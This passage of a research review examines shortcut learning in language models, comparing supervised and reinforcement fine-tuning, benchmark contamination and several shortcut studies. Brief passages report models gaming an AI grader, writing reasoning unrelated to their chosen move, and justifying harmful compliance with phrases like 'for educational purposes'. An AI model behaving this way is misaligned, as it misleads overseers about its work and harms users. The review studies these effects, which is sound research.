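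The dip does not explain the failure in the card game. When Lin and colleagues repeated that experiment, accuracy under changed instructions usually rose briefly and then collapsed as training continued. Their training data had fixed prompts and bare answers, and more passes through such data add no new incentive for a model to use the instructions. The two studies also measured different things. Better coding after training on mathematics is useful transfer, but it does not show whether the model would respond to a changed rule.

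Ren and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, using the same questions and the same number of updates. The supervised model did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, with mixed results elsewhere. They caution that the two methods used different amounts of computation and that GRPO is sensitive to reward design. The supervised model also had the advantage of training on a larger model's solutions.

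Training on long reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. After this training, 67.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses to such requests used phrases such as "for educational purposes" to justify complying, compared with 6.3% before training and 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the exploratory reasoning.

### Matching the number of examples

Comparisons between the two methods often use the same questions but very different numbers of answers. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 tasks in other areas. With reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight answers per question, its average score on those tasks rose from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one correct answer per question, roughly 15,000 in all, did clearly worse.

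The researchers then enlarged the supervised dataset. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as had appeared during reinforcement learning, the supervised model performed almost as well as the model trained with reinforcement learning. When they added about 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total of about 138,000 answers in reinforcement learning, it performed as well or better.

Surprisingly, imitating wrong answers helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that this is because these answers still contain correct steps. They also think that larger datasets help by including rare solution methods. A language model identified 138 methods in the training answers, and models trained on more answers used the rare methods more often in other subjects.

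A proof about a one-layer model supports this explanation. In the proof, reinforcement learning rewards every correct method, so the model learns them all equally, while supervised fine-tuning teaches only the methods that are common enough in the data. But the proof assumes that the irrelevant parts of a question always point to a wrong answer, so it doesn't cover spurious features that earn the reward.

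Some of the difference in scores may have little to do with reasoning. MMLU-Pro, one of the 12 tasks, consists of exam questions with up to ten options. The reinforcement-trained model scored 45.7%, but some of the supervised models trained on one answer per question scored about 1%. Random guessing would score far higher than 1%, so these models probably often failed to give their answers in a form the scoring program could read.

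### Rewards that retrieve memorised answers

Improvement after reinforcement learning is not always a sign of better reasoning either. Some researchers found that Qwen models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models had already seen the questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark. From this alone, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen could not complete any of the problems in a benchmark released in May 2025, after Qwen 2.5.

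Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on them, eventually beyond the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. The new experiment also used a graded reward instead of a simple right or wrong, so contamination was not the only difference between the two experiments, but it is still the most likely explanation for the earlier gains.

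A random reward can help a model recall a memorised answer because of how GRPO limits updates. In one update, a token's probability can typically move by at most 20% of its current value in either direction. A token with a probability of 50% can move between 40% and 60%, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel out. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible, so only decreases are limited and likely tokens tend to become even more likely. This favours memorised answers, which consist mostly of such tokens.

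This problem does not affect the card game or Sokoban, because programs generated their puzzles. It is more relevant to the other comparisons, since Ren and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both tested Qwen models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Wu and colleagues found signs of memorisation in Qwen 3 as well. Results on non-mathematical tasks are therefore more informative, although Qwen 2.5 also appeared to have memorised parts of LiveCodeBench.

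### What reinforcement learning inherits from earlier training

Chess lets researchers control a model's entire training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They fine-tuned the models on written lines of possible moves, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with one best move at each step. A model earned a reward only if it got every move right.

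Over the range they tested, puzzle accuracy approximately followed this formula:

accuracy = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ a fixed reference amount of that computation. The first term is the accuracy at C₀, which was higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. The second term adds g to the accuracy for each tenfold increase in C, and g was larger for models pretrained on more data. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern.

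The researchers also tracked the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured, even though training rewarded only correct solutions. In larger models, the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly.

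These results partly support Han and colleagues' argument that pretraining can leave a model in a local minimum. Reinforcement learning did find some moves that were almost absent before, but it worked much better when pretraining had gone well.

The supervised stage can also affect whether a model's written reasoning matches its answers after reinforcement learning. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned one version of Qwen 2.5 7B to name the best chess move immediately and another to write out the best line of four to six moves, counting both players' moves. After reinforcement learning, both played about equally well, but the first version's reasoning often did not match the move it chose, while the second's did. The reward depended on the model's answers, so the first version could succeed by choosing a move on immediate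 judgement and writing largely unrelated reasoning.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues also tried a more explicit approach, using a program to turn a chess engine's search into prose free of factual errors. This data was harmful as the main addition to the training set, perhaps because it contained few informative moves among many stock phrases.

### How much the algorithm matters

With fixed prompts and narrow data, the choice of algorithm can make a very large difference, as with the navigation scores of 1.3% and 91.8%. Much of this gap comes from the damage supervised fine-tuning can do to an ability the model already has. Better data can prevent that damage, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning with better data outperformed reinforcement fine-tuning on most tests.

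Reinforcement learning's more lasting advantage may be that it produces good training data. In Hou and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, the model averaged 42.5 on tasks outside mathematics after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on a matched number of answers from a larger model gave 39.7, but using answers from the reinforcement-trained model gave 42.1. Changing the source of the answers therefore closed 2.4 points of the 2.8-point gap, leaving at most 0.4 for the algorithm itself. The best mixture of the two sources scored 42.6. These are small differences from one model, but they suggest that supervised fine-tuning can reproduce most of reinforcement learning's gains once a reinforcement-trained model is available to supply the answers.

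Developers who use reinforcement learning still have good reason to vary the prompts, because a shortcut that never fails in training earns the full reward. A clearer comparison of supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning would test each method on fixed prompts and on varied ones, with and without written reasoning, using demonstrations that did not come from a reinforcement-trained model.

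## Shortcuts observed in large released models

Developers of current large models filter their training data heavily and rely on reinforcement learning, so experiments on small models may not predict how the large ones behave. Researchers can test a released model by changing something in a question that should not affect the answer. If the answer changes, the model may be using a shortcut. Finding out which part of its training is responsible is much harder, because developers rarely disclose the training data.

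### Early evidence from 2023 and 2024

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis that models accept a conclusion because it is familiar from training text, regardless of the premise. They asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether statements such as "George Bush is a politician from Texas" were true, false or unknown. They also paired each statement with a randomly chosen premise about the same names that does not imply it, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". The models wrongly accepted the inference about twice as often when they had labelled the conclusion true on its own (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). About 10% of the random premises did imply the conclusion by accident, which adds some noise to these results.

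The models were also 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept an inference when the premise used a rarer expression than the conclusion. Fine-tuning later strengthened this frequency bias in smaller models. McKenna and colleagues could not count expressions in the training data, so they used Google's counts from books.

They attribute both biases to pretraining, because LLaMA and PaLM had them without any fine-tuning. This is a sound argument that the biases do not require fine-tuning, but it does not show whether fine-tuning made them stronger or weaker in GPT-3.5, since the study did not compare that model with its pretrained version.

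*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested six shortcuts, using HANS and altered versions of MNLI. GPT-4 scored 100% on the HANS pairs where simple word overlap misleads, but 73.5% on those where the false conclusion was a continuous string of words from the premise. For example, "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" does not imply "The senators contacted the artists".

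Adding an irrelevant true statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis lowered GPT-4's accuracy on MNLI from 85.6% to 54.3%. This was meant to test whether negation words lead a model to predict contradiction. Some of the loss may come from the strange wording, because adding repeated phrases such as "red is red", with no negation, also lowered accuracy, to 67.4%. GPT-4 scored 67.3% on the negation test when it had worked examples and wrote out its reasoning.

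Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 accepted nearly every word-overlap pair when the prompt contained examples but no written reasoning. It scored 100% on pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer and 3.6% on pairs where the rule gives the wrong one.

### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a less obvious shortcut, in which a model links the grammatical structure of a sentence to a subject area. In their example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar structure.

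They first planted the link deliberately. They took facts derived from Wikipedia in 17 categories, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a creative work, and gave each category its own sequence of parts of speech. The sentences stated only that two things were related, for example that one "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the other. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples, then tested the same kinds of facts in their own category's structure and in another category's. The table shows accuracy with the category's own structure, then with the other one:

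| Wording of the test sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Opposite meaning | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

The models scored 41 to 54 percentage points lower when sentences with the training wording used another category's structure, and the largest model's score fell the most. Reversing a sentence's meaning made little difference as long as its structure stayed the same.

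However, the models scored low on random words with the same parts of speech, so structure alone was not enough. By the researchers' criteria, a model that relies on structure should do well on those sentences too. The models had probably learned something narrower, such as particular kinds of words in a particular order.

The link may also not have been spurious. The sentences were deliberately vague, so their form was often the only sign of which fact to supply. A model that has learned to respond to a certain structure with a genre is not clearly wrong when it doesn't give a country. The experiment shows that models readily learn to use structure, but it is weaker evidence that they use it when the wording makes the question clear.

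Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same shortcut in released models, using tasks from FlanV2, a collection of training data built from fixed prompt templates. They could not tell which examples a model had seen with which template. They therefore counted a template as familiar for an example if the model answered it correctly, and as unfamiliar if it did not. These are the scores after they replaced words in the templates with synonyms:

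| Model | Sentiment: familiar → unfamiliar | Inference: familiar → unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% → 48% | 61% → 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% → 44% | 53% → 22% |
| GPT-4o | 69% → 36% | 44% → 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% → 33% | 84% → 81% |

The researchers conclude that OLMo 2 and both GPT-4o models rely on the shortcut, and that Llama 4 more likely memorised the answers. But their way of sorting the templates produces some of the gap by itself, because a model that fails on one prompt will often fail on a near-copy of it, whatever the reason. Some of the groups also seem to have been very small, since many sentiment scores are multiples of a sixth or an eighth.

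Only OLMo 2 is known to have been trained on these tasks. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, and they did not test any models trained to reason in writing.

### Belief bias in 14 models

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and asked whether each conclusion followed. They measured belief bias, the preference for believable conclusions, as the difference in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict. These are seven of the models:

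| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% |

The large gaps are misleading because half of the syllogisms used nonsense words, and the researchers counted all of those conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 syllogisms where logic and belief "agree" are invalid, while 58 of the 78 where they "conflict" are valid. A model that labelled every syllogism invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, and would appear to have a large belief bias.

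Some models came close to doing this. Qwen3-Next Thinking recognised only 43% of the valid syllogisms and almost never accepted an invalid one. A model with those error rates whose answers did not depend on belief would show a gap of about 30 points, slightly more than Qwen's 28. By the same calculation, error rates alone would produce about 43 of the 47 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 23 of the 32 for Llama 3.3 70B, so some of the 70B model's gap may be real belief bias.

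The results for the best models are more reliable because these models made almost no mistakes of any kind. Four of them had gaps of less than two points. The researchers adapted the syllogisms from published psychology studies, so a model could have seen some of them before. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash is unlikely to have relied on remembered answers, because it gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions 99.2% of the time.

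GPT-OSS-20B did far better than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so size does not explain the differences. Poddar and colleagues attribute them to architecture and training. This is plausible, especially since fine-tuning on nonsense syllogisms removed a similar bias from Llama 3 8B. But the 14 models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered.

### Shorter reasoning after irrelevant text

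Models that reason in writing have a weakness that tests on isolated questions don't reveal. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five such models 400 olympiad mathematics problems, first on their own and then after a long passage of Shakespeare:

| Model | Accuracy: alone → after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens: alone → after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | 28,771 → 16,415 |
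| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | 9,240 → 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | 24,180 → 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% → 80.3% | 23,090 → 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | 29,615 → 23,380 |

Shorter reasoning is not always worse. The largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, occurred when Gemini answered science questions after an unrelated exchange, yet its accuracy fell by less than a point. For the two models examined more closely on the mathematics problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones.

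The models briefly dismissed the extra text as irrelevant and did not seem confused by it. They mostly cut back on checking their answers. On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first possible answer only 12% sooner with the Shakespeare added, but its reasoning after that point was 36% shorter.

To find out whether the extra text caused this, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue under different conditions. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when given the problem alone, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Since the preceding reasoning was identical, the irrelevant text must have made the model more likely to stop.

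This is a shortcut only in a loose sense, because the irrelevant text affects how much the model checks its answer without pointing to any particular answer. Still, the model's behaviour depends on a feature unrelated to the task, and this sometimes causes wrong answers.

Rodionov and colleagues tried to correct the problem by fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B on a tenth of its original supervised data, with irrelevant text or conversation added to most of the examples. Before this fine-tuning, 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text cut the model's reasoning to 71% of its normal length. Afterwards, the same amount cut it only to 98%.

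The model had learned to write as much as before, but its accuracy recovered much less. Accuracy with the irrelevant text rose from 91.4% to 93.8%, but accuracy without it also rose, from 94.5% to 96.1%, so the drop caused by the text shrank only from 3.1 to 2.3 points. After a long unrelated conversation, the drop grew from 5.4 to 6.3 points.

### Easy questions asked several ways

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the most recent broad test of reliability. It has 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

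Most of this drop could come from occasional random mistakes, so it does not show that the models are sensitive to wording. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will give four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time. Detecting a shortcut would require knowing whether a model fails repeatedly on one variant and succeeds repeatedly on another.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. If that share also holds for the five best models, which miss 2% to 4% of the questions, their other mistakes affect only about one question in a hundred. Shortcuts in reading or reasoning would then cause few errors on these questions.

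The visual mistakes are harder to classify. A model that miscounts the mugs may have failed to detect the steam, or it may have taken a shortcut by assuming that hot drinks steam. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text, which suggests that the models often lacked the visual information they needed.

Other recent tests also point to poor perception. *TuringSpace* (2026) had models solve interactive visual puzzles and attributed 57.1% of the failures to perception. Misjudged depth was the most common cause for every model, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In one case, a model tried to straighten a crooked photograph, checked it, judged it level and submitted it still 3° off.

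*HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that eight models all failed on the same 461 of 2,876 visual questions in each of three runs, and treats these failures as evidence of a common limit on ability. That is probably right for most of the questions, although models trained on similar data could also share a shortcut. A direct test would compare ordinary pictures with unusual ones that are equally easy to see. A model with poor vision should do badly on both, while one that relies on what is typical should fail mainly on the unusual pictures.

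### Whether shortcuts are disappearing

Some well-known shortcuts have nearly disappeared from the best models. GPT-4 did not make the simple word-overlap errors that BERT had made, and several models from 2025 show almost no belief bias. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress on its easy questions over six months. Better training explains more of this improvement than scale does, since large models such as PaLM-540B and Llama 2 70B still had strong biases.

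But researchers had already described most of these shortcuts, so developers could have trained against them. A model that no longer relies on word overlap may still use shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for. For example, standard benchmarks present each question alone, so they would not detect the effect of irrelevant text.

Reinforcement learning may also favour shortcuts that satisfy the grader. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is his impression, not the result of a controlled test, but a model could behave this way and still get excellent benchmark scores.

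The evidence best supports a modest version of the optimistic view, that the best models make fewer mistakes on known shortcuts and on easy questions. It does not show how many unknown shortcuts remain, and neither do failures found by searching for them. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so their results do not show how often models fail on ordinary questions. It would be better to search several generations of models in the same way, with the same effort, and count the failures found in each.

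### What observation can show about the cause

Contamination can make a shortcut seem to have disappeared. HANS has been public since 2019, so GPT-4's perfect score on it could partly reflect training on similar pairs. Kelly and colleagues reduce this risk by publishing only about a fifth of their questions.

Researchers sometimes use patterns of mistakes to argue against contamination. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that people averaged 82.5% on the questions DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8% on those it got wrong. The paper argues that a model which had memorised the answers would have done well on nearly all the questions, and concludes that the models were reasoning. The argument against memorisation is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the models were reasoning. People use shortcuts too, and a model that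 had learned these shortcuts from human writing would make the same mistakes.

It can also be unclear which rule a model should have followed. *CogGym* (2026) describes a game where players see 15, 39 and 35 and judge whether 41 belongs with them. Only 18% of 11 people thought it likely, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 always answered yes because all the numbers are odd. The models used the first simple rule that fitted, which could lead to shortcuts elsewhere, but nothing in the game makes "odd numbers" the wrong rule. The researchers chose this example because people and models disagreed on it.

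Even when two released models clearly behave differently, researchers can rarely tell why, because the newer model usually has different data, a different size, more reinforcement learning and longer written reasoning. Comparing versions of one model from successive stages of training avoids much of this problem, but is possible only when the developer releases them.

Olmo 3's developers released versions of the model from different stages of training, and Rodionov and colleagues used them to trace the effect of irrelevant text. The ordinary instruction-following version wrote longer answers after the Shakespeare passage. The reasoning version wrote 29% less at the end of supervised fine-tuning, and 22% less after preference training and reinforcement learning, the final stages. The shortening therefore probably began when the model learned to reason from examples, and the later stages reduced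 it only slightly.
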